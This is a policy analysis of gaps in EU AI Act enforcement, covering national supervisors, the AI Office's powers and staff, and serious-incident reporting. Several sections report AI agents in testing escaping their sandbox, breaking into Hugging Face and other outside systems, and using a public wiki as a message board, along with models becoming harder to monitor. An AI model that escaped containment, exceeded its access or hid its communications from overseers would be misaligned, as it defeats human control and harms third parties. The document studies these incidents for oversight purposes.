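These providers knew when enforcement would start, so for them *a* was practically 1. The risks and burden of complying may better explain who published early. According to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), all four early summaries were for small or open-source models. Open-source projects often describe their data anyway, and Bria AI reported using only licensed material. The threat of lawsuits gives a large provider that trained on much of the internet more reason not to comply, because one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

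Complying with the chatbot rule can take very little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that checked its chat feature against the rule before the rule took effect. The feature had a name resembling that of a well-known chatbot, a common AI icon and an opening message warning that AI makes mistakes. The company concluded that it already complied, and the check and the paperwork took about two hours. This is a single company that was willing to let researchers watch, but when compliance takes so little work, even a tiny expected fine would be enough to motivate it.

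Compliance with the duty to mark AI-generated content is harder to assess. About 190 signatories of a voluntary code have promised to provide tools that detect their marks, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). However, the Act doesn't require independent testing of the marks, and the companies control the tools. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence of how many marks work, and an authority would need technical staff to find out.

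### Why some companies comply anyway

Some companies comply everywhere because one of their markets has a working supervisor and making a separate version for each country isn't worth the trouble. Leaving the EU market is also rarely attractive. Johnson and colleagues identified only 42 sites, out of the 27,303 they studied, that blocked EU visitors after the GDPR.

Business partners can also impose requirements. In 2020 the advertising association IAB Europe replaced its system for passing on visitors' consent choices, and websites that adopted the new version had to review their vendors. Average vendor use fell by 7.1% between August and October, about twice the fall around the French deadline, although over a longer period. The system existed because of data protection law, but the immediate pressure came from IAB Europe and from Google, which had agreed to join the system.

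A bank that buys an AI hiring system will be responsible for how it uses the system, and may ask the seller for proof of compliance long before any authority does. An insurer could ask for the same proof before covering a company against claims. How often either happens is unclear, but both are more likely for expensive systems sold to large customers than for a furniture shop's chatbot.

### Nobody to ask

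An enforcement vacuum also hurts companies that want to comply. The Danish employers' complaint, reported by B.T., was about guidance as much as enforcement. The Commission can supply some guidance, but it published its guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026, 13 days before those duties began, according to *Watermarking* (2026). General guidelines also can't cover every question about a particular product. A national authority would normally answer such questions.

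Some companies will turn to online compliance checkers instead. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that nine of the 12 tools it compared covered the transparency duties, but only three covered the assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. Many stopped at the point where a company has to produce evidence. A company may finish such a questionnaire believing it has done enough. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018), a study of websites after the GDPR, warned that uncertainty about the law could produce this false sense of compliance.

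A company that complies before guidance exists also risks paying to redo some of the work. Suppose the company in the worked example spends its €1 million, and there is a 30% chance that a later supervisor reads the rule differently and makes it redo half the work. Its expected cost rises to €1.15 million. Waiting for the supervisor's advice avoids that risk, so the lack of guidance makes delay more attractive even to a company that wants to obey the law.

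Smaller suppliers may also lose business. In the week after the GDPR took effect, concentration among website vendors rose by 17% on a standard index, mainly because sites kept Google and Facebook and dropped others. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have offered a better product or seemed legally safer. A shop that can't find out whether a small company's chatbot meets the AI Act has a similar reason to buy from a well-known company, even if the small one has followed every rule.

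## The Commission's own gap in supervising frontier models

The European Commission's AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a missing national authority in Austria or Greece does not affect enforcement of those rules. A country without an AI supervisor may have nobody to check a furniture shop's chatbot, but the AI Office still supervises the frontier model inside it.

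The AI Office had no enforcement powers over model providers until 2 August 2026, and it may now lack the resources to use them.

### Twelve months of duties without powers

From 2 August 2025, every provider of a new general-purpose model had to document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI among these risks.

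Until August 2026, the Commission could ask providers for information but could not make them answer. It relied mainly on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that turns providers' duties under the AI Act into concrete steps, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

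Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while those that don't follow it have to show compliance in their own way. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has also promised to trust signatories more and to send non-signatories more requests for information. This was a weak threat in the first year, since the Commission could not yet send binding requests. Signing the code did not guarantee compliance either. Blankvoort and colleagues could not find training summaries from companies including Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, all of which had signed.

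Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported in July 2025 that the Commission also planned to rely on "qualified alerts", formal warnings about systemic risks from a panel of independent scientists. The panel did not exist yet, and the Commission was still inviting experts to apply the day before the duties began (European Commission, *EU rules on governance start to apply*, 2025). It appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel could issue alerts for at most the last two of the twelve months. The legislators had intended the AI Office to lack powers that year, but had not planned for the panel's absence.

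During this gap, the AI Office could only hold informal talks with providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The best argument for the delay was probably that it gave providers time to prepare.

The drawback became clear in spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm. The Commission had no right to examine the model, so AI companies decided what it could see and when. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission. OpenAI offered the Commission itself access to its newest model. According to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*, OpenAI was the first company to do so, while Anthropic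 had met EU officials at least four times without making a similar offer.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission's new powers may have helped, but Anthropic had made its offer to ENISA before those powers took effect.

The extra year that older models have, until August 2027, matters less for frontier models than for others, since developers replace them so quickly.

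### What the AI Office can do now

The AI Office's powers over model providers come from four articles of the Act:

| Article | Power | When the AI Office can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Test the model, or have independent experts test it, with access through an interface or to the source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel |
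| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When the provider breaks the rules or the model poses a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives false or incomplete answers, refuses access or ignores a required measure |

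Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's owner, Alphabet. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for companies that withhold information or refuse access, not the 1% he gives. With a lower ceiling for refusing access, a company might find it cheaper to refuse than to let the AI Office discover a serious breach.

A company that ignores a request from the Commission normally risks a fine only after ignoring a second one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Before requiring a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This could produce results much faster than a fine that the company contests in court for years, but if the promises are vague, the procedure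 would mostly help the company avoid enforcement.

Withdrawing a model is the strictest measure, but how well it would work depends on how the model was released. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off access for customers in the EU. If a company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people can keep using the copies they have downloaded.

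The AI Office is also still working out how to test models. It has consulted experts on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*) and invited participants to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

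### The first requests for information

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. It had sent questions about security to some developers of the "most advanced" models, and questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

Other accounts of these requests differ slightly. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, the Monday of that week. Cornelißen writes that more than 30 providers received formal requests, without separating the two groups. According to Virkkunen, that number applies only to copyright, and the Commission has not said how many companies received the security questions.

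The security questions covered how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said in October that the questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The copyright questions went to companies that had not published their training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. These companies had therefore gained at most a year from the lack of enforcement.

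The first group may not have included the companies of most interest. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters) reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its powers began.

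Talks and voluntary documents were not enough. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, says the AI Office had found their documents insufficient and sent them formal requests. In November the Commission asked both for more information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

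As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has used only its power to request information. It has not announced a compulsory evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

Critics wanted the Commission to act sooner and go further. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had met the OpenAI incident with "silence". The Commission's powers had not yet begun, and it was in talks with OpenAI within days. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". In November, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell published an open letter calling on EU leaders to go beyond information requests if necessary, up to fines and removing models from the market. They also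 argued that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU must be able to check those claims.

On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had defended its record, saying that the Act was "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports. He was right about the powers, but "fully enforced" overstated the Commission's record, which consisted of three weeks of questions.

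The Commission's record under the DSA suggests that the pace is not unusual. The largest platforms' duties began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. However, the DSA enforcement team was larger and had experience from competition cases.

The Commission may also have political reasons for caution. In July, after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Most frontier developers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act would probably cause a similar reaction. There is no evidence that this prospect has held the AI Office back.

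### How many people do the work

News reports give several figures for the AI Office's staff, partly because they count different teams:

| When | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 40 of 140 | Staff working on AI safety | Agence Europe |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 38 of 145 | The AI safety team | Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | 34 of 145 | The regulation and compliance team | Soares |

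The first three figures probably describe the same team. The 40 may be rounded, and the difference between the 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and Soares's 38 could come from a vacancy or a different way of counting. The best estimate seems to be 38, because Soares got that figure from a Commission official. Touzet's figure of "about 35" people working on enforcement is close to the size of either team alone, but leaves out the other.

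The safety and compliance teams together have 72 people. Not all of them work on frontier models, because the AI Office also supervises certain AI systems. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If the EU approves all 38 and they all go to these two teams, the total would be 110.

The campaign group Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is more than four times the size of the current safety team and a little over twice the size of the two teams together. Pour Demain wants stricter enforcement and was one of the groups behind the November letter, so its target is not a neutral estimate of the staff needed. But the current numbers look small. The AI Office's safety team, which covers the riskiest models in the whole EU, is smaller than the AI staff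 Germany planned for the Bundesnetzagentur alone.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that researches and tests frontier models, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It was set up without the power to demand access to a model or fine a developer, so it has depended on developers' cooperation. The AI Office also depended on cooperation until August 2026. It can now demand access to models, but it has far fewer people than the Institute to make use of that access.

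Outside help reduces the shortage somewhat. The AI Office can appoint experts to carry out evaluations, ENISA tests models for cybersecurity risks, and the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, as the European Commission notes. But most of the panel's 60 members have other jobs, mainly at universities. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

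The small number of frontier developers also helps. If there were ten, the safety team would have almost four people for each. That may be enough to read a company's documents and ask good questions, but probably not to repeat its safety tests for every new model.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The July attack on Hugging Face began when AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. California has sued OpenAI over the attack. Whether the AI Act covers it depends largely on an exemption.

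Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market, so that developers can experiment without first meeting all the requirements for a finished product. Constantin reports that lawyers have argued this exemption puts the companies' tests out of the AI Office's reach.

The answer may differ between the two models that powered the agents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not released. The exemption covers only what happens before a model is on the EU market, so it would be hard to apply to Sol if Sol was already there. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different version, because its researchers had turned off the safety filters that customers' versions have. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined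 to say which versions are available in the EU.

For the unreleased model, the AI Office has two possible arguments. One is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. This argument seems weak, because the Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside.

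The better reading of the Act is that its duties apply before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also count a model's life cycle from the start of its main training run, long before release. It would make little sense for the Act to require companies to manage the risks of development and then exempt everything that happens during it. But a court might reconcile the duty with such an exemption by holding that the duty begins only once a company has put the model on the market, or is about to. A company could then use a dangerous model internally indefinitely, provided it never sold it in the EU.

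The Act probably covers Sol's part in the test, but whether it covers the unreleased model's part will remain unsettled until the Court of Justice rules. This matters because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies' internal models are often more capable than their public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. A broad exemption would leave the AI Office with no authority over models at the stage when they may be most dangerous. Even under a narrow exemption, the Office's strictest measure, removing a model from the market, does little about a model that is not on the market.

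The attack took place about two weeks before 2 August, when the Commission's powers began and Article 101 started to apply. The principle that there can be no penalty without an earlier law would therefore probably rule out a fine for any breach that had ended by that date. The AI Office can still ask what happened and require OpenAI to improve its safeguards.

### Which incidents companies must report

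Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty was already in force when the Hugging Face attack happened, and OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office.

It is unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software platform does not obviously fit, though it might count as harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights rules if the agents reached personal data. The code of practice explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives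 signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report one after they learn of their model's involvement.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents of this kind may not be. By contrast, the consultant Bas Hennis suggested in September, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, that the company may not have been required to file. A company in doubt is probably safer filing a report, especially since the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

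However, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on one incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

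Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported it, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not. Euractiv takes the missing reports as a sign that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The Act makes a narrow reading easy because a company judges first whether its own incident was serious, so the AI Office may never hear of one that the company considers minor. A provider's workers can now report possible violations through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which may bring some of these incidents to light.

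American state laws would not necessarily have required a report either. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena applied to the Hugging Face attack. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack met all these conditions. The EU's reporting duty is probably somewhat broader, because it does not depend on deception and the code explicitly covers cyberattacks.

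If the RubyGems incident was serious enough to report, it could also illustrate how a fine for conduct during the gap might work. The agents' activity in May came too early for a fine, but a duty to report arguably continues until the company files the report. OpenAI had not filed one by mid-September, six weeks after the Commission's powers began on 2 August, so the AI Office could try to fine it for the delay since that date. The office would first have to show that the incident was serious, which will be difficult while the facts are in dispute.

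## Where frontier oversight still depends on national authorities

The AI Office supervises every general-purpose model, but people usually encounter a frontier model inside a product, such as a recruitment tool or a bank's credit check. Article 75 of the AI Act determines who supervises the product. The AI Omnibus rewrote that article in July 2026, and the new text is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

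### What Article 75 gives the AI Office

The AI Office is now "exclusively competent" for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The same applies to AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise systems that a company built on its own model, but did not make that power exclusive.

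National authorities keep four kinds of system even if one company made both the model and the system:

- AI related to products under the EU's product safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts
- AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic
- AI that helps courts to research and apply the law
- AI "provided by" police forces, border authorities and financial institutions

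According to the recitals, the exceptions exist mainly because some sectors have their own supervisors. For frontier developers, the first two exceptions probably matter most. If a developer turns its own model into a diagnostic device or a safety control for the power grid, a national authority supervises the result. Member states therefore still supervise some of the uses in which a faulty model could do the most physical harm.

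The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions covers only AI systems that these bodies provide themselves, and it makes a difference only if they also developed the model, which few police forces do. The law firm Cooley describes the exception more broadly, as leaving law enforcement, border management and finance to national authorities. If OpenAI built a police tool on its own model and sold it to a police force, the AI Office would apparently supervise OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the exception applies to police and border authorities at all, because it refers to Article 74(6), which covers only financial institutions.

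Article 75 also leaves the supervision of most deployers to national authorities. Suppose an Austrian advertising agency uses ChatGPT to make a fake photo of an actor holding a client's product, and publishes it without a label. The AI Office enforces OpenAI's duty to mark the image as AI-generated, but enforcing the agency's duty to label it falls to an Austrian authority. At the end of July, Austria had no such authority.

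### One model, four uses

The table shows four products that use the same frontier model. The bank and the police force each build their own system on the model, which makes them providers.

| Use | Supervisor of the provider | Main rules that already apply | High-risk rules start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office | Prohibitions, chatbot notice, marking of output | Not high-risk in ordinary use |
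| Recruitment tool from an unrelated firm | National market surveillance authority | Prohibitions, and the chatbot notice if it talks to applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring system built by a bank | National financial supervisor | Prohibitions | 2 December 2027 |
| Police force's tool for judging the reliability of evidence | Data protection authority or a similarly independent body | Prohibitions | 2 December 2027 |

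If the police tool is already in use by December 2027, the force has until 2 August 2030, the later deadline for existing public-sector systems.

For the **developer's own chatbot**, a missing national authority makes little difference, because the AI Office handles complaints and fines itself.

The recruitment tool depends much more on national authorities. If a country hasn't named an authority, a rejected applicant has nobody in their own country to complain to. If it has named one without giving it powers, the authority can write to the firm but can't order it to change anything. For now, these gaps matter mainly if the tool breaks a prohibition, for example by inferring applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews.

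From December 2027, an under-resourced national authority may have the hardest job. If a recruitment firm's AI tool rejects more women than men, the authority has to find out whether the fault lies in the firm's settings or in the underlying model. *Article 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in a paragraph the Omnibus left unchanged, lets an authority ask the AI Office for information about the model if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. But the authority must first have made every appropriate effort to get the information itself, which one with two AI specialists may be unable to do.

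The bank probably has a named supervisor, because Article 74(6) of the AI Act gives the job to the existing financial supervisor unless the state chooses another body. That supervisor may still lack the power to enforce the Act, if national law contains no penalties for breaching it, or the resources, if its staff understand credit risk but not language models. It can use its ordinary powers under banking law in the meantime.

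The police tool is the most worrying case. The state has to designate a supervisor for it under Article 74(8), and the role can remain unfilled if it doesn't. A witness whose statement the tool rates as unreliable may never learn that the tool exists, so complaints are a poor substitute for inspections. The Act already bans police from predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, but in a country without an authority, a police force could break that ban without any AI supervisor noticing.

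### What the AI Office needs from national authorities

The AI Office can learn about a model's faults from the products built on it, and national authorities supervise most of those products. The table lists the main channels between the Office and these authorities. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the articles that the Omnibus did not change, such as 65, 73 and 74(11).

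| Channel | Article | Has it failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from the public | 85 | Some countries have no recipient (documented); the AI Office missed something important as a result (inferred) |
| Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | 73, 75(1a) | Not yet tested, because the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| National requests for the AI Office to act | 75(2a), 75a(2) | Inferred |
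| Inspections and joint investigations | 74(11), 75(1b) and (1c), 75a(4) and (5) | Inferred |
| Exchange of experience in the AI Board | 65, 66 | Inferred |

Complaints about the recruitment tool go to a national authority, and Article 85 does not require the authority to forward them to the AI Office. Even a well-staffed authority might therefore fail to pass on a useful complaint. The recruitment firm can complain directly to the AI Office under Article 89 if it thinks the model's developer is breaking the Act, for instance by withholding documentation. That helps with problems the firm notices and wants to report, which may not include discrimination by its own product.

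Incident reports will matter more from December 2027. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, and that authority must immediately notify the Commission. If recruitment firms in five countries discover the same fault in one model, but two of those countries have no authority, the AI Office might hear of only three incidents and take longer to recognise that the model is the common cause. The model's developer may have to report the fault separately under Article 55, but only if it learns of the fault, the model has systemic risk and the incident counts as serious.

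When a provider under the AI Office's supervision reports an incident with a high-risk system, the AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If that country has no such authority, there is no one to receive the information.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a system such as ChatGPT can ask the AI Office to act under Article 75(2a). The authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" and must describe the facts and the rules at issue. The AI Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. But the request must go through the country's single point of contact, so a financial supervisor in a country without one can't use this procedure as written. It could probably rely instead on Article 75a(2), which lets an authority send a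 request on suspicion alone and doesn't mention a contact point, but sets no deadline for the answer. No such request appears to be public.

The AI Office has inspection powers over AI systems but not over the models themselves. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. If the company obstructs them, the national authority has to help and can call in the police. The national authority can also investigate on the AI Office's behalf. In a presentation on its proposal, the European Commission compared this assistance to the help it gets from national authorities in competition cases.

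Most large American developers have their EU headquarters in Ireland, which designated its authorities in 2025, so the AI Office should have a national authority to help it inspect them. Mistral is based in Paris, and in June 2026 France had only a legislative proposal to designate its authorities. If Mistral refused to let inspectors examine its chatbot, the AI Office might struggle to find a French body with the duty and the power to help. There is no sign that the company would refuse.

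The AI Office depends most on national help when it needs access to a public body's data or AI system. Under Article 75(1c), the relevant market surveillance authority must assist it. If OpenAI sold a police tool built on its own model, the AI Office could supervise OpenAI but would need the national authority's help to see how the tool worked inside the police force. The Act doesn't specify what happens if that authority doesn't exist.

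Joint investigations under Article 74(11) have a similar weakness. They cover high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in at least two member states, but a country with no authority can't contribute investigators.

Every state has a representative on the AI Board, even those with no supervisor, so the Board's problem is inexperience rather than empty seats. The Irish presidency of the Council chaired the Board's tenth meeting on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Board agreed that future chairs would be elected for two years, Uuk reports, and states exchanged experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices. This exchange evidently works to some extent, but a government that has never handled a complaint has little to contribute.

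This year's best-known complaint about missing information concerned what a developer tells the Commission, not the work of national authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, so the complaint may be about timing. Even perfect national authorities in all 27 member states might not have changed what the developer told the Commission.

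### A wider remit for a small office

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed centralising oversight of "a large number of AI systems". This closes the gap for some of the most popular products, since people in Austria and Greece now have a supervisor for ChatGPT and Gemini. But it adds work for an AI Office that already had few staff to supervise frontier models.

The AI Office's new remit has no minimum size. If a start-up trains a small general-purpose model and builds a chatbot on it, only the Office can supervise that chatbot under the AI Act. If the Office is busy with escaped OpenAI agents, it will presumably leave the start-up until later, and a national authority can't take over even if it has time.

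This exclusivity makes delay more harmful. Under the GDPR, other authorities could at least object to Ireland's draft decisions, even if they waited years for them. A national authority that thinks the AI Office is too slow can only send it a request under Article 75 and, if the request is refused, receive the reasons. The authority may still use other laws, such as consumer protection law.

From December 2027, the AI Office will also be responsible for the outside assessments that some high-risk systems within its remit need before sale. The Commission has to entrust this work to notified bodies, which national notifying authorities must first approve, so the centralised task will still depend on member states.

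The Omnibus provides for the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum. The Office can recover its costs, including staff costs, from companies that break the rules, but only after it has investigated them. It may also borrow experts from national authorities if they agree, but authorities short of specialists are unlikely to lend them.

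*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that found staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement. The German MEP Axel Voss also said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Both criticisms concern the Act or the AI Office in general. Nobody has yet documented a case in which the additional AI systems drew staff away from frontier models, so the overload remains a plausible prediction.

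The Commission is now writing procedural rules for these new cases. On 12 October it published a draft regulation on proceedings over AI systems, which it planned to adopt by the end of the year (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Separate rules for its proceedings over general-purpose models date from July.

The draft would let a company under investigation see the evidence only through outside advisers, which would protect other companies' secrets but make it harder for the company's own engineers to respond. Any of six investigative steps would restart the AI Office's five-year limitation period for fines, up to a total of ten years.

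If a provider ends a breach on 1 March 2027, the AI Office normally has until 1 March 2032 to fine it. If the office takes one of the six steps on 1 March 2031, it has five years from that date, until 1 March 2036. A further step could extend the deadline to 1 March 2037 if the ten-year limit runs from the end of the breach. These extensions would make a small office less likely to lose a case because time ran out. But the office could also let cases wait longer, and customers gain little from a decision about a chatbot that the company replaced years ago.

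In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Uuk and Andrš broadly support the rules on access to the file and time limits, but want stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information and equal treatment on procedural deadlines. Protecting outsiders is especially important where national authorities are missing, because the AI Office then relies more on researchers, competitors and business customers for information. A small firm that depends on a developer's model may keep quiet if the developer could identify it from the file.

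### ChatGPT under two laws

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the 45 million threshold, and it has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

The AI Office already supervised ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The designation gives the office a second ground for supervision, and the four exceptions in Article 75 don't apply to that ground. If OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT that counted as a medical device, the AI Office would seemingly supervise it under the AI Act, whereas a national authority would supervise the same feature in a separate OpenAI app.

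ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine may also change who supervises other companies' products. A firm that uses OpenAI's model in its own recruitment website does not inherit ChatGPT's status, as PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* notes, so it stays under its national authority. But if the firm offers the same tool inside ChatGPT, the tool is arguably "integrated into" a very large search engine, which would move it to the AI Office. A firm with a strict national authority could try to switch supervisors this way, although its new supervisor would be the one that already oversees OpenAI.

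ChatGPT's supervision now involves two Commission teams. The DSA covers how the service affects its users and society, including risks to elections and children, while the AI Act also covers how OpenAI develops and tests its models. A ChatGPT answer about an election could raise questions under both laws. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

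As with Grok, an examination of ChatGPT under the AI Act would start from OpenAI's DSA risk assessment. The company may not have finished one yet, but the AI Office can investigate without it.

Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface sees the main remaining gap between the two laws as institutional. According to Uuk, she recommends that the DSA team and the AI Office link their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. The Omnibus makes this harder. Its recitals allow information obtained under one law to be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees, and Article 75a allows information the AI Office collects about AI systems to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. The DSA team may ask the AI Office for its opinion on a risk assessment. But to use the AI Office's documents against OpenAI, it needs OpenAI's consent or has to request the documents again under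 the DSA.

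## Ways to prevent or close the gap

Infringement cases against late governments take years, and private lawsuits work only for some duties. Lawmakers can do more when they write or amend the law. They can postpone the duty, delay only the penalties, set up the authority before the duty begins, or provide a substitute in case a government is late.

### Why the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules

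In the Omnibus's preamble, the European Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. They wrote that these delays "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the duties and could make compliance much more expensive.

The AI Act presumes that a company complies if it follows an official ("harmonised") standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 31 August 2025 deadline for delivering the standards for high-risk AI. Without them, a maker of hiring software has to work out for itself what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a future supervisor may disagree.

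The European Commission had proposed a flexible start. Its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national governments, explains that the rules would have applied once the Commission confirmed that enough standards or guidelines were available, or on fixed final dates if it never did. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, puts the maximum delay at 16 months. The legislators dropped the flexible start and kept the final dates.

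Neither version made the start depend on states appointing their authorities, although the lack of authorities was one reason for the delay. A state can therefore reach December 2027 without a supervisor, as it could in August 2026.

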